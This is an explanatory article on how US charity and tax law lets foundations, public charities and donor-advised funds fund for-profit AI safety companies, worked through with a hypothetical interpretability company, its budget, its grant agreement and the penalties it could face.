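# Charitable funding of for-profit AI safety research: what charity law allows and what funders do

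## Who can fund a safety company, and why charity law intervenes

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Universities, nonprofit institutes and for-profit companies all do it, and the companies often publish research while selling tools based on it. Much of the private money meant for the field is held in foundations, public charities and accounts that donors have opened at charities. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to make several investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies over the coming years.

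A private investor can fund a for-profit AI safety company for any reason, but a charity has to show that the payment either serves a charitable purpose or is a sound investment of money that will later serve one. In the United States, most of the detailed conditions come from federal tax law, and they depend on the kind of funder and what the funder gets in return.

### The tax bargain

A US charity is an organization that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. It must pursue purposes listed in the statute, such as charitable, scientific, educational, religious or literary ones. In return, its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, within limits, and the charity pays little or no tax on most of its earnings. Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) projects that the income tax deduction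 for gifts will cost $78 billion in fiscal year 2026, excluding the cost of the exemption for charities' own earnings and the estate tax deduction.

A donor in the top tax bracket with an income of $10 million who gives $2 million in cash to a private foundation saves about $682,500 in tax, roughly a third of the gift. Under the rules in force since the start of 2026, the donor cannot deduct the first $50,000 (0.5% of income), and each dollar of the remaining $1.95 million saves at most 35 cents. The money then grows almost untaxed. A foundation with $24 million of net investment income owes 1.39% of it, about $334,000, while a corporation paying the 21% corporate rate would owe about $5 million. If the donor had sent the $2 million straight to a company, they would have received no charitable deduction.

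Other taxpayers have therefore contributed part of the foundation's money, and the law limits who may gain from it. The law forbids private inurement outright, so a charity's assets or income may not pass improperly to its own insiders. It allows private benefit, which is any gain to private persons from a charity's activity, only if that gain is incidental to the public benefit. A payment to a company nearly always raises the question of private benefit because a company has shareholders.

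### The funders

Every 501(c)(3) organization is either a public charity or a private foundation. A public charity has broad public support or a qualifying function, such as running a school or hospital. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company, and mostly makes grants to others. According to the Congressional Research Service, foundations face stricter rules because donors take the tax deduction at once, the charitable spending may come decades later, and the people in control are often the donors. Congress responded in 1969 with special excise taxes, which work in practice as prohibitions and quotas.

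- A foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year. Spending that counts toward this figure is a qualifying distribution.
- It may not engage in self-dealing, which is a prohibited transaction with a disqualified person, even on fair terms. Disqualified persons are the foundation's insiders in the eyes of tax law: its substantial contributors, its managers, their families, and entities they own beyond set thresholds (for a corporation, more than 35% of the votes). A disqualified person may not even sell the foundation a $1 million painting for $100, to take an example from Nonprofit Quarterly, though giving it the painting is fine.
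- It may not keep excess business holdings, the part of its stake in a company above a legal ceiling, counted together with its insiders' stakes. Schmalbeck (2024), a law professor, observes that the rule effectively rules out anything close to a controlling interest in a business.
- It may not make investments so risky that they jeopardize its charitable purposes.
- It may not make a taxable expenditure, a payment that breaks the grant rules. Lobbying is one example. An open-ended grant to an organization that is not a charity is another.

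A donor-advised fund is an account owned by a public charity, called the sponsoring organization. Once a donor contributes, the sponsor has legal control of the money and the donor can only advise on its use, including by recommending grants, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. In practice, sponsors follow nearly all of this advice. The United States had about 1.8 million of these accounts in 2023, holding $282.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The accounts have no minimum payout, but they are subject to some foundation-style restrictions that don't apply to the sponsor's other money, including one that covers grants to companies.

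Individuals can also fund a company directly or through a limited liability company (LLC) that they own and use for giving. Neither the individual nor the LLC has charitable status, so they don't have to meet a charitable-purpose test, but they can't deduct money that goes to a business. The Council on Foundations' *Corporate Foundations and Grants to Non-Charities* describes the same trade-off for corporations that give directly. They can fund non-charities without the oversight that a foundation must exercise, but they cannot deduct the grant.

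### The recipients

The simplest recipient is a public charity. A foundation can give it money for general support and let the charity's board decide how to spend it. A research project without charitable status can receive funding in a similar way through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and controls the money for the project.

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders and exists to make money for them. A public benefit corporation appears to fall between an ordinary company and a nonprofit. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, have chosen this form. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines it as "a for-profit corporation" whose charter names one or more public benefits. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit or benefits.

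Being a public benefit corporation gives a company no special tax status. Clerky's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a handbook for startups, states that choosing the form does not affect a Delaware company's federal tax status. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Information* makes the same point about that state's version, which gets no exemption and is taxed as a regular business corporation. The label also doesn't help a foundation justify an investment. When the Treasury finished its rules on charitable investments, some commenters asked for examples featuring benefit corporations. The Treasury declined because such status "is not determinative" of the outcome, according to the text in Tax Notes' *IRS Issues Final Regs on Program-Related Investments* (2016).

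The form is also a weak guarantee that a company will stick to its mission. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to the people meant to benefit, and only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the form changes little, because directors of ordinary Delaware corporations already have wide discretion to put safety first if they can plausibly tie it to long-term value. A charity that wants its money spent on safety research therefore has to get that promise in a contract.

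### The running example

The rest of this discussion uses a hypothetical company as an example. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation that publishes interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI models when they produce their outputs, and sells monitoring software to businesses that use AI. The company is raising $10 million at a valuation of $40 million after the round, so the new investors together will own a quarter of it and are valuing the business at $30 million without their cash.

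A private foundation with $400 million in assets wants to contribute $2 million, or 0.5% of its assets, to a safety company. If it buys shares on the same terms as other investors, it will own 5% of the company, which is above the 2% threshold for bringing a Delaware lawsuit. A grant would not give it that right. If the $2 million counts as a qualifying distribution, it will cover a tenth of the roughly $20 million the foundation must pay out this year.

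The problem is that the company publishes research on how AI models function, which looks like science in the public interest, but also sells monitoring software. Money paid into the company's general account pays for both.

### Can a foundation pay a company at all?

A charity can fund a for-profit company, though many people believe it cannot. A law firm's page, *Public Benefit Corporations Become Law in Minnesota*, says that nonprofits "generally cannot donate funds to a for-profit enterprise," including a public benefit corporation. Bruckman-Gorak notes in *Private Foundations and For-Profit Organizations* that many are surprised to learn otherwise.

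The law prohibits foundations from funding noncharitable organizations, but the exceptions are wide enough to be useful. According to the IRS's *Grants to noncharitable organizations*, a foundation may make a grant to a body outside section 501(c)(3) if the grant is itself a direct charitable act or a program-related investment, or if the foundation has reasonable assurance that the recipient will use the money exclusively for charitable purposes. For that assurance, the recipient must keep the money in a separate fund and the foundation must exercise expenditure responsibility, meaning the checks, written agreement and reports that the law requires when a foundation pays most recipients that are not public charities. Exponent Philanthropy's *Expenditure Responsibility* lists for-profit corporations among the possible recipients. Foley & Lardner's *Can a Private Foundation Make Grants to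 Organizations Other Than Public Charities?* calls the procedure somewhat cumbersome but says that many foundations use it regularly.

People probably hold the mistaken belief because it is true of the most familiar kind of gift. If the example foundation donated $2 million to the company for general support, some of the money would go toward selling software, and the payment would be a taxable expenditure. Even a restricted grant can be penalized if it enriches the owners too much. Bruckman-Gorak puts the penalty for substantial private benefit at 20% of the grant, or $400,000 in this example.

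### Four routes for the money

The foundation could make a $2 million grant for the interpretability research alone. It would receive no shares or repayment, and the grant would count toward this year's payout.

The foundation could make a program-related investment (PRI), which is a loan, share purchase or guarantee made mainly for a charitable purpose, with profit not a significant purpose. The IRS accepts that a PRI can be equity in a for-profit company, and a potentially high return does not by itself disqualify it. The foundation might get the same 5% stake that a venture investor would get for $2 million, but it would need to show that it would not have invested without the charitable purpose. A PRI can count toward the 5% payout (The Conversation, *What's a program-related investment?*). It also requires the grant paperwork, because the IRS treats PRIs as grants under the expenditure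 responsibility rules.

The endowment could buy the shares as an ordinary investment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Expenditures for noncharitable purposes* (2012), buying assets to earn income for charitable use is not ordinarily a taxable expenditure, so the foundation would not have to prove that the company's work is charitable. It would still have to satisfy the rules on prudence, risk, ownership and insiders, and the purchase would not count toward the payout. An investment of this kind chosen partly because it fits the charity's mission is usually called a mission-related investment. According to Adler & Colvin's *Final PRI Regulations Released* (2016), a 2015 notice from the Treasury and the IRS allows managers to consider an investment's link to the foundation's purposes and does not require them to pick only the investments with the highest returns or the lowest risks.

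Last, the foundation could pay the company as a vendor, for example to test a particular AI model and publish the results, or to supply monitoring software to a charity that needs it. The company could keep its profit on the job. The work has to serve the foundation's own charitable program, and the price has to be reasonable, because the same regulations ordinarily treat unreasonable fees for services as taxable expenditures.

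The table shows which of these routes are open to each kind of funder. "Open" means that the law permits the route, though a given board or sponsor may still refuse it.

| Funder | Grant | PRI | Endowment investment | Purchase of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Open: charitable use only, separate fund, expenditure responsibility | Open: charitable purpose first, expenditure responsibility | Open: prudence, ownership ceiling, no self-dealing | Open: reasonable price, charitable need, normally no insider as seller |
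| Public charity | Open: no set procedure, but must ensure charitable use | Open: same idea, though the legal test is written for foundations | Open: state rules on prudent investing | Open: reasonable price, charitable need |
| Donor-advised fund | Open: sponsor's consent, charitable use, expenditure responsibility | Depends on the sponsor: charitable purpose, foundation-style checks | Depends on the sponsor: ownership ceiling can apply | Unusual: the sponsor, not the donor, must be the buyer |
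| Individual or LLC | Open: no deduction | No such category: may invest on any terms | No endowment: buys shares like any investor | Open: an ordinary contract |

Public charities have the most freedom of the three charitable funders, though less than the table alone suggests. The Council on Foundations advises them to follow most of the procedure for foundations anyway, because they must still be able to show where the money went.

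The rules in the donor-advised fund row are the least settled. Council on Foundations' *Community Foundations and Grants to Non-Charities* confirms that these funds can lawfully make grants to non-charities with expenditure responsibility. The IRS (2023) proposed fuller regulations on what counts as a taxable distribution from a donor-advised fund. According to Council on Foundations' *Community Foundation Public Policy Update* (2026), a senator was still pressing the Treasury secretary in June 2026 to finish the donor-advised fund rules.

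## Deciding whether the research is charitable and who benefits

Before choosing among the four routes, a foundation has to decide whether the company's work serves a charitable, scientific or educational purpose, and whether the gain to the company's owners is incidental to the gain to the public. Both must be true for a grant, a PRI or a purchase of services for the foundation's own program, but not for an ordinary endowment investment.

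Most of the law on these questions comes from disputes about whether an organization should be tax-exempt, not whether a charity should have paid a company. The same tests matter to a funder because a charity's money must serve charitable purposes wherever it goes. The IRS's *Disqualifying and Non-Exempt Activities, Inurement and Private Benefit* (2025), a staff guide with no legal force of its own, cites a 1968 ruling that a charity can fund non-exempt organizations without endangering its own tax-exempt status, provided it keeps control and discretion over the use of the money for charitable purposes.

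If the example foundation misjudged one $2 million grant, it would probably not lose its exemption, because the grant is such a small share of its assets. It would more likely owe the excise tax on taxable expenditures.

### What makes research scientific

Safety work could qualify in more than one way. The Treasury regulation on exempt purposes, the IRS's *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2012), counts the advancement of science and the lessening of government's burdens as charitable, and treats instructing the public on useful subjects as educational. A free course on evaluating AI models might qualify as educational. Most technical research fits best under the scientific heading, which has the most detailed rules. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60* reduces these rules to two tests: the research must further a scientific purpose and be in the public interest.

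The test of purpose treats basic and applied research alike. A study of how to detect deception by an AI model can qualify even if engineers start using the method the next month. But the regulation excludes activities that ordinarily accompany commercial or industrial operations, such as routine product testing and equipment design. These rules date from the early 1960s and don't mention software. By analogy, fixing bugs, tuning a tool for one customer and running standard checks before a release look like ordinary commercial work, while inventing a new way to measure whether a model is hiding its abilities looks like research.

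The regulation offers three ways to show that scientific research is in the public interest, and a project needs only one:

- The public can get the results, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulas, on a nondiscriminatory basis.
- The researcher does the work for the US government, one of its agencies, or a state or local government. A foreign government's AI safety institute is not on this list.
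- The research is directed toward benefiting the public. Examples include looking for a cure for a disease, and gathering scientific information that then appears in any form available to the interested public.

Publication is therefore not an absolute requirement, but for a company it is usually the easiest evidence to produce.

### How open the results have to be

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) covers when commercially sponsored research must be published to count as research in the public interest. It concerns a nonprofit that did contract research for companies, which paid for the work and owned any resulting patents. For most projects, the nonprofit published all the relevant information during the work or soon after it ended, waiting only long enough for the sponsor to protect its patent rights. The IRS accepted these projects as research in the public interest. It treated projects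 as an unrelated business when the nonprofit agreed to keep results secret for the sponsor's business reasons, or to withhold them while the sponsor postponed its patent application to control when they were disclosed.

The ruling also requires the researchers to release substantially all the information about the results that would be useful to the interested public, and the text of a patent is not enough. If the example company announced in a blog post that it could detect deception in AI models, but left out the method and the evidence, it would probably fail this test. It could delay a paper for a few months while its lawyers prepared a patent application, but not for a year to keep the results from a competitor.

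Unlike the businesses in the ruling, which paid for the research and got the patents, the company in the example would keep patents on research that a charity paid for. Charitable money would therefore create private property. The foundation's case is stronger if the company also agrees to license the project's tools and patents openly. The regulation does let a research organization grant exclusive rights to an invention if that is the only practicable way to put it to public use. That exception might suit a drug that nobody would develop without exclusivity, but it is hard to invoke for software, which others can copy at almost no cost.

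The ruling does not address safety findings that could be dangerous to publish immediately, such as a reliable way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Both kinds of secrecy that the IRS rejected served the sponsor's business, so a funder could argue that a delay to let developers fix the flaw serves the public instead. That reading seems reasonable to me, but it is only an argument by analogy. A foundation would be safer if it agreed on a release date in advance and required the company to publish whatever was safe to share in the meantime.

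Sharing results openly does not by itself make research charitable either, so a funder also has to consider who benefits. In Revenue Ruling 69-632, the IRS considered an industry association that paid outside institutes for research, published the results and licensed its patents royalty-free to applicants who met its quality standards. The IRS ruled that the association did not qualify under section 501(c)(3), because the research was meant to find new uses for the industry's own products.

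### Where the private benefit doctrine comes from

*Private Benefit Under IRC 501(c)(3)*, a training text for IRS staff by Megosh, Scollick and colleagues, traces the private benefit doctrine to the requirement in section 501(c)(3) that a charity operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes. The section does not contain the words "private benefit", but the Treasury regulation interprets that requirement to mean that a charity must serve a public rather than a private interest.

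The leading case on the word "exclusively" is *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945). The bureau was a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that warned the public about swindlers, taught consumers to buy intelligently and gave its information away. It sought a refund of social security taxes under an exemption worded almost the same as the one for income tax. The U.S. Supreme Court refused because an important part of the bureau's work was to promote a profitable business community as well as an ethical one. A single substantial non-educational purpose disqualifies an organization from the exemption, no matter how many educational purposes it has.

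In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the U.S. Tax Court extended the doctrine to benefits for outsiders. The academy trained people to work on political campaigns. It had a regular faculty and curriculum and did not require applicants to declare a party, but it had grown out of a training program run by the National Republican Congressional Committee, which gave it furniture and computers. The academy argued that only benefits to its own insiders could count against it. The court disagreed and denied it tax-exempt status, finding that the school substantially benefited Republican candidates and organizations.

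Megosh and colleagues take their definition of private benefit from this case: "nonincidental benefits conferred on disinterested persons that serve private interests." They contrast the academy with a school for bank employees that did qualify. Any bank employee in the area could join, so the benefit did not go to a single bank. If the school had trained only one bank's staff, they write, it would not have qualified. This suggests that a safety funder can more easily defend funding a method for monitoring many developers' models than one that works only with the grantee's product.

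Paying a fair price does not always solve the problem. The regulation gives the example of a charity whose only activity is teaching a program owned by its president's company. The company sets the tuition, supplies the trainers and collects royalties. The charity fails the test even if the royalties are reasonable, because the whole arrangement serves the company. An occasional purchase from a safety company at a market price is very different. A foundation that built an entire program around one supplier would be closer to this example.

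### Incidental in kind and in amount

A private benefit is acceptable if it is incidental in both kind and amount. It must be a necessary by-product of the work that benefits the public, and it must be insubstantial compared with the public benefit.

The IRS guide illustrates the first requirement with two neighborhood groups. One treated the water in a large lake that the public used for recreation. Lakefront property owners benefited, but nobody could have cleaned the lake without helping them, so the group qualified. The other group planted trees and picked up litter on a single city block. Only people who lived, owned property or did business on the block could join. The IRS concluded that the group mainly served its members' property interests.

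An art gallery in the same guide exhibited local artists' work, kept 10% of each sale and gave the artists the rest. The public could enjoy the art, but the gallery fails the test because its payments to the artists were too large to be incidental.

Megosh and colleagues compare the private gain with the public benefit of the specific activity alone, so the example foundation can't offset a bad grant with the good done by its other grants. They also warn that a private benefit is more likely to be substantial when it is easy to quantify or goes to a small group. A company's shareholders are a small group, and investors put a price on their shares at every funding round.

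Scholars, including the law professor John Colombo, have complained that the doctrine is vague. Megosh and colleagues concede much of this, saying that the analysis is difficult to apply in practice and that a benefit can be incidental in one case and not in another. The doctrine sets no percentage below which private gain is safe, and they tell examiners to weigh the facts and circumstances.

The best defense of this vagueness is that a fixed rule would be easy to exploit. Megosh and colleagues describe an organization, created by three restaurant owners in Burlington, Vermont, that gave poor people money to leave town. On paper it was helping people in need, but the Tax Court found that its true purpose was to remove disruptive homeless people from the area around the businesses. A court applying a rule based only on who received the money would have missed that purpose. This is why courts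 want flexibility, but it doesn't help a foundation's lawyer predict the outcome of a close case. The lawyer can often do more by changing the project's terms so that the case is no longer close.

### Three projects at the example company

Suppose the example company offers the foundation three ways to spend its $2 million. The answers below apply the rules and are not IRS decisions about AI companies.

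| Project | What the public gets | What the owners get | Likely answer as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published interpretability study with free tools | Findings, methods and working code | Reputation, expertise and a head start | Charitable, with incidental private benefit |
| Confidential evaluation for a paying client | Perhaps a safer model, but no results | A fee from the client and a subsidy from the foundation | Not charitable |
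| Proprietary monitoring software | Perhaps safer AI systems at the customers' businesses | A product to sell | Not charitable |

The grant for the interpretability study would pay for four researchers and their computing for two years. They would publish their methods and results and release their tools under an open license that lets anyone, including competitors, use and modify them. The research has a scientific purpose, and it is in the public interest because it would be published. The company's staff would learn a lot and its reputation might improve, but it is hard to see how the company could do the study without those effects.

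Some details could still weaken the case that the grant is charitable. If the free tools worked only with the company's paid software, they would function partly as advertising. If the researchers spent a quarter of the budget connecting their tools to that software, $500,000 of the grant would pay for product development. The foundation could require that the tools work without the company's software and exclude the integration work from the budget.

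If an AI developer hires the company to test a model before release and keeps the report private, the work may not count as charitable, even though it may well lead the developer to make the model safer. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS denied charitable status to a nonprofit that mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, although the tests were needed to meet federal drug requirements.

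The IRS has ruled similarly in more recent decisions. *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017) denied exemption to a multiple sclerosis research group that devoted about 80% of its activity to drug companies' clinical trials. The companies controlled the data, the intellectual property and the timing of publication. *Determination Letter 202126024* (2021) denied exemption to an organization whose entire revenue came from three service contracts, finding that its research for drug companies was commercial. In *Determination Letter 202242010* (2022), the IRS objected to a proposed grain-processing facility partly because private companies could test their technology there and keep the results secret. These letters are not precedents for other taxpayers, but they show how the agency applies the regulation.

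If the company relies on a different exempt purpose, "testing for public safety," that doesn't help a foundation much. This purpose includes testing consumer products under the regulation, but section 170(c)(2)(B) of the tax code, which lists the purposes that foundation grants may serve, leaves it out. The IRS also refused to accept the inspection and certification of cargo containers as either public safety testing or science, according to its 2025 guide.

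The evaluation would have a much stronger case for being in the public interest if the foundation chose the model, the company developed a new testing method, and the method and results were published without needing the developer's approval. Research done under a contract with a US government agency could also be in the public interest. In either case, the work would have to be more than routine testing.

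Developing better monitoring software is not charitable merely because a foundation believes it would make AI safer. In Revenue Ruling 65-1, the IRS found that a foundation did not qualify as charitable when it funded research on labor-saving farm machinery for particular commercial operations and kept the rights. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021) reached a similar result for a group that combined research software with science education. The group expanded its educational work but still did not qualify, because the software remained a substantial commercial purpose.

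An open license would help more than a promise of good intentions, because releasing the code for anyone to use would make the results available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis. The foundation would still need to show that it was paying for research and not ordinary product design.

Affordable access is another way to make the project charitable. Suppose the software normally costs $50,000 a year. At that price, $2 million would buy two years of access for 20 nonprofit hospitals. If the company charged $10,000 a year, the same money would cover 100 hospitals. The foundation would be paying to help charities operate safely rather than to build a product, and the discount would be evidence that the public gets most of the benefit. Access terms like these can also support a PRI.

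### Does every grant enrich the shareholders?

One could object that these distinctions are artificial because any money given to a company makes its shareholders richer. If the company already planned to spend $2 million on the interpretability study, a grant would free up that money for its software business. The owners could gain up to $2 million, about 7% of the company's $30 million value before the round, and the public would get no additional research.

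The objection is right about that grant, but it is much weaker if the company would not have done the study without the grant. The $2 million would then go to researchers and computing providers, and the owners would gain expertise, reputation and any advantage from seeing the results first. A foundation can test this by asking what research the company has already budgeted for and what it would cut without the grant.

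The law also allows the owners to gain something. The lakefront owners probably became wealthier when their lake got cleaner, and the group that cleaned it still qualified. Revenue Ruling 76-206, which Megosh and colleagues describe, is a less favorable precedent for the foundation. A nonprofit wanted to keep classical music on the air in its community, so it found sponsors and subscribers for a commercial radio station. The station didn't control the nonprofit or receive money from it, and the organizers seem to have cared only about the music. The IRS denied the nonprofit an exemption because its work increased the station's revenue.

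The difference seems to be whether the public benefit depends on a business succeeding. People could enjoy the clean lake whether or not the nearby property owners made money, but listeners got their music only if the radio station stayed in business. The published interpretability study is more like the lake, since other researchers could use it even if the company failed. A general grant to help a promising safety company survive is more like the radio station. It may be a good way to make AI safer, but it relies on the company's commercial success to help the public.

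The foundation should also be able to explain why it chose this company. Megosh and colleagues treat a failure to compare prices or consider other suppliers as a sign of private benefit. Special expertise, access to unusual data or a lower price would be good reasons to fund a company. If a university lab could do the study equally well for the same $2 million, the foundation would find it harder to show that the benefit to shareholders was necessary.

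## Making a grant to a company

The example foundation can pay for the interpretability study with a $2 million grant if it concludes that the study is charitable and that any gain to the company's owners is incidental, and if it exercises expenditure responsibility. Section 4945(h) of the tax code defines this as making all reasonable efforts, with adequate procedures, to see that the company spends the money only on the stated purpose, to get full reports on the spending, and to report in detail to the IRS.

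Under the Treasury regulation reprinted in Missouri Southern State University's *Federal Regulations*, a foundation is "not an insurer" of what its grantee does, so it doesn't have to guarantee the result. The procedure ordinarily protects the foundation even if the company secretly spends some of the grant on lobbying. But the foundation has to complete every step. The law firm Adler & Colvin says in its *Expenditure Responsibility Primer* (2010) that the process is not particularly difficult, but that foundations must follow it strictly.

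### Checking the company

The foundation must first make a limited inquiry, thorough enough to give a reasonable person assurance that the company will use the money properly. It looks at who runs the company, what they have done before, and anything the foundation already knows or can readily find out about the company's practices. A large or long grant calls for more checking. If the company has already spent several of the foundation's grants properly and reported on them, the foundation ordinarily needs no new inquiry.

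A foundation may still be able to make a grant after its inquiry turns up a problem. In one of the regulation's examples, a new organization with no experience of managing grants asks for money to open drug clinics. A reference mentions that one of its officials has an arrest record, so the foundation checks police records and interviews his probation officer. It concludes that he is rehabilitated and that drug users are more likely to trust the organization's local officials than outsiders. Under the regulation, this inquiry is sufficient. A safety startup that has never received a grant can also pass, provided the foundation investigates any problems it finds.

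For a $2 million grant to the example company, the foundation might read the founders' earlier research, call their former colleagues and review the accounts. It should ask whether the company has enough cash to last until the study ends. It should also ask who owns the shares, because a stake held by a foundation insider could raise self-dealing problems. The regulation doesn't list notes of the inquiry among the records a foundation must keep, but Adler & Colvin recommend keeping them because the foundation has the burden of proof in an audit.

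### The written agreement

An officer, director or trustee of the recipient has to sign a written commitment that clearly specifies the purpose of the grant. The company must agree to:

- repay any money it does not use for that purpose;
- send full annual reports on its spending and progress;
- keep records of receipts and expenditures, and let the foundation see its books at reasonable times;
- keep the money out of lobbying, election campaigns, voter registration drives, grants that break the foundation rules, and anything else that is not charitable.

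The lobbying ban matters to AI safety companies because some of them have views on AI legislation and a business interest in it. The statute, as reprinted by Missouri Southern State University, still lets foundation money pay for nonpartisan research and for technical advice that a government body or legislative committee requests in writing. A researcher paid by the grant could therefore answer a Senate committee's written questions about detecting deception in AI models. The company could use its own money, but not the grant, to urge senators to make monitoring software mandatory.

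The foundation can use the same agreement to require the features that made the study charitable, such as publication, an open license, and tools that work without the company's software.

### A separate fund

The company must also agree to hold the grant in a separate charitable fund, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to keep the money there until it has spent it. Mixing the grant with other money would make it hard to tell what the grant had bought, but a recipient that is another private foundation can do so unless the funder objects.

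It is less clear whether a "separate fund" must be a separate bank account. Adler & Colvin list this among their ten "puzzling problems" and write that a grantee must either hold the money in a separate bank account or at least account for it separately. A separate bank account is safer and costs almost nothing compared with a $2 million grant. The company would probably still pay its researchers through its usual payroll, then reimburse itself from the project account each month for the hours they worked on the study.

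The IRS recently approved a similar structure, according to Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 202531009* (2025). A foundation proposed grants with inquiries, written agreements, separate charitable accounts and reports, and the IRS ruled that the grants would be qualifying distributions. However, the recipients were foreign charities, and the ruling is not a precedent.

### Why the grant should pay for a project

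The regulation allows an expenditure responsibility grant for general support, but only if the recipient uses all the money for charitable purposes. Another foundation can usually meet that condition because its whole program is charitable, but a company that also sells software can't. Adler & Colvin therefore advise that a grant to an organization with non-charitable activities must fund specific charitable projects, not general operations.

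This restriction is a drawback for a young company. If a large customer left halfway through the study, the company could not use the grant to keep the rest of the business running, even if its survival would do more for AI safety than the study. An investment is usually more suitable for a funder that wants to support the whole company.

Spending that departs from the original budget is not a diversion if it fits the purpose and terms of the grant agreement. The wording of the purpose therefore affects how much freedom the company has within the project. A grant "to develop and publish methods for detecting deception in AI models" would let the researchers abandon a method that fails and try another, but a grant "to complete the experiments in the attached proposal" might not. A grant "to advance AI safety" would be too loose, because the company could argue that it covered the monitoring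 software.

### Salaries, overhead and equipment

Suppose the company has shortened the study from two years to 18 months, with the same four researchers and more computing. The budget could look like this:

| Cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $1,200,000 | Four researchers at $200,000 a year each |
| Rented computing | $450,000 | A cloud account used only for the study |
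| Equipment | $60,000 | One server |
| Travel, supplies and publication | $50,000 | Estimates |
| Overhead | $240,000 | The study's share of rent, accounting and other common costs |
| **Total** | **$2,000,000** | |

The grant can pay ordinary salaries, but only for time spent on the study. If one researcher spent a day a week helping the product team, the company would have to cover a fifth of that person's cost, or $60,000 over 18 months. Time sheets are the simplest evidence of how staff divide their time. The company should pay any bonuses tied to software sales from its own money.

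The expenditure responsibility rules set no percentage limit on overhead. The example company has 20 employees and spends $800,000 a year on common costs. The four researchers are a fifth of the staff, so their share is $160,000 a year, or $240,000 for the whole study. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2025) allow a foundation to allocate the costs of its own charitable programs by any reasonable method it uses consistently, such as dividing pay by time and rent by floor space. A company could sensibly use the same methods. It should leave out the costs of marketing and raising money from investors, and it should not add a profit margin, which would go to the owners and not the research.

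Equipment is harder because it may outlast the project. The regulation allows a grant to pay for capital equipment. But if the product team borrowed the server for three months, the company would have diverted three months' rental value. The server might still be worth $25,000 when the study ended, so the agreement could require the company to pay the foundation that amount or give the server to a university. Renting computing power avoids most of the problem, which is why the budget includes only one server.

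### Reports from the company and to the IRS

The company has to report to the foundation after each of its accounting years until it has spent the whole grant. Each report covers how the company used the money, whether it complied with the agreement, and how far the research has progressed. A final report accounts for all the spending, including salaries, travel and supplies. The foundation can rely on these reports without checking them independently unless it has reason to doubt them.

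The foundation then reports the grant on Form 990-PF, its annual tax return. It must give:

- the company's name and address;
- the date and amount of the grant;
- its purpose;
- how much the company has spent;
- any diversion the foundation knows about;
- the dates of the company's reports;
- the date and results of any checks on those reports.

If the company's own report contains all of this, the foundation can simply attach it.

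The foundation must also enter a code on the form showing what kind of organization received each grant. The code is "NC" (not otherwise classified) for a company and "PC" for a public charity. The IRS does not accept "grant" or "contribution" as a description of the grant's purpose. The foundation has to answer "Yes" on line 5a(4), which covers grants that need expenditure responsibility, and repeat that answer every year while the duty continues. It does not owe tax on the grant if it has followed the rules, because the grant then falls within an exception and the foundation can answer "No" on the next line.

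If both organizations use the calendar year, the schedule could be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January–February 2027 | The foundation makes its inquiry and records the results |
| March 2027 | The company signs the agreement and opens the project account |
| April 1, 2027 | The foundation pays $1.3 million and the study begins |
| February 15, 2028 | The company reports on its spending through December 2027 |
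| March 1, 2028 | The foundation pays the remaining $700,000 |
| May 15, 2028 | The foundation files its 2027 return |
| September 30, 2028 | The study ends and the company returns any unspent money |
| February 15, 2029 | The company sends its final report |
| May 15, 2029 | The foundation files its 2028 return |
| May 15, 2030 | The foundation files its 2029 return, the last to include the grant |

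The May dates follow the usual deadline, which pdfFiller gives as the 15th day of the fifth month after the foundation's tax year ends. The foundation can get an automatic six-month extension. Each year's return must include any grant for which a report was outstanding at any time in that year. The final report on the 18-month study is outstanding until February 2029, so the grant appears on three years of returns.

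The law doesn't require two payments, but splitting the grant lets the foundation read the first report before it pays the remaining $700,000. It also means only $1.3 million counts toward the payout for 2027, and the rest counts in 2028.

The foundation must keep the agreement, the company's reports and any audit reports at its main office for the IRS.

### If the company misuses the money

Suppose the February 2028 report shows that the company spent $150,000 of the computing budget on testing its monitoring software. This is a diversion, but the foundation can still avoid the tax. To do so, it must take all reasonable and appropriate steps to recover the money or have the company restore it to the project account, and to make sure the rest of the grant goes to the study. It must also hold back the $700,000 until the company promises not to divert any more money and takes what the regulation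 calls "extraordinary precautions" to prevent it. Those might include having an outside accountant approve each withdrawal.

The cost of a weaker response depends on which part the foundation neglects:

- If it makes no effort to recover the money and sends the second payment anyway, the taxable expenditure is $850,000 and the initial tax is $170,000.
- If it pursues the $150,000 properly but sends the second payment without getting the promise and the precautions, the taxable expenditure is $700,000 and the initial tax is $140,000.

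The foundation may have to sue, unless it almost certainly couldn't collect. The rules are stricter if the same company diverts the foundation's money again. The foundation then can't resume payments until the company has actually restored the missing money, and if the company doesn't, the foundation must try to recover the entire grant.

The foundation can also owe the tax if the company fails to submit a required report, even if the company has spent every dollar properly. The foundation can avoid the tax if it made the inquiry, got the agreement and reported the grant to the IRS. It must also make a reasonable effort to get the company's report and withhold all further payments to the company, including those under other grants, until the report arrives.

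### What the taxes cost

Now suppose the foundation pays the company $2 million without any of these steps. The whole payment is a taxable expenditure.

| Who pays | Initial tax | Additional tax if nobody corrects the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 20%, or $400,000 | 100%, or $2 million |
| Managers | 5%, or $100,000, but the cap is $10,000 | 50%, or $1 million, but the cap is $20,000 |

In the worst case, the foundation would pay $2.4 million in tax on top of the $2 million it gave the company. That tax would come out of money meant for charity. The managers together would owe at most $30,000.

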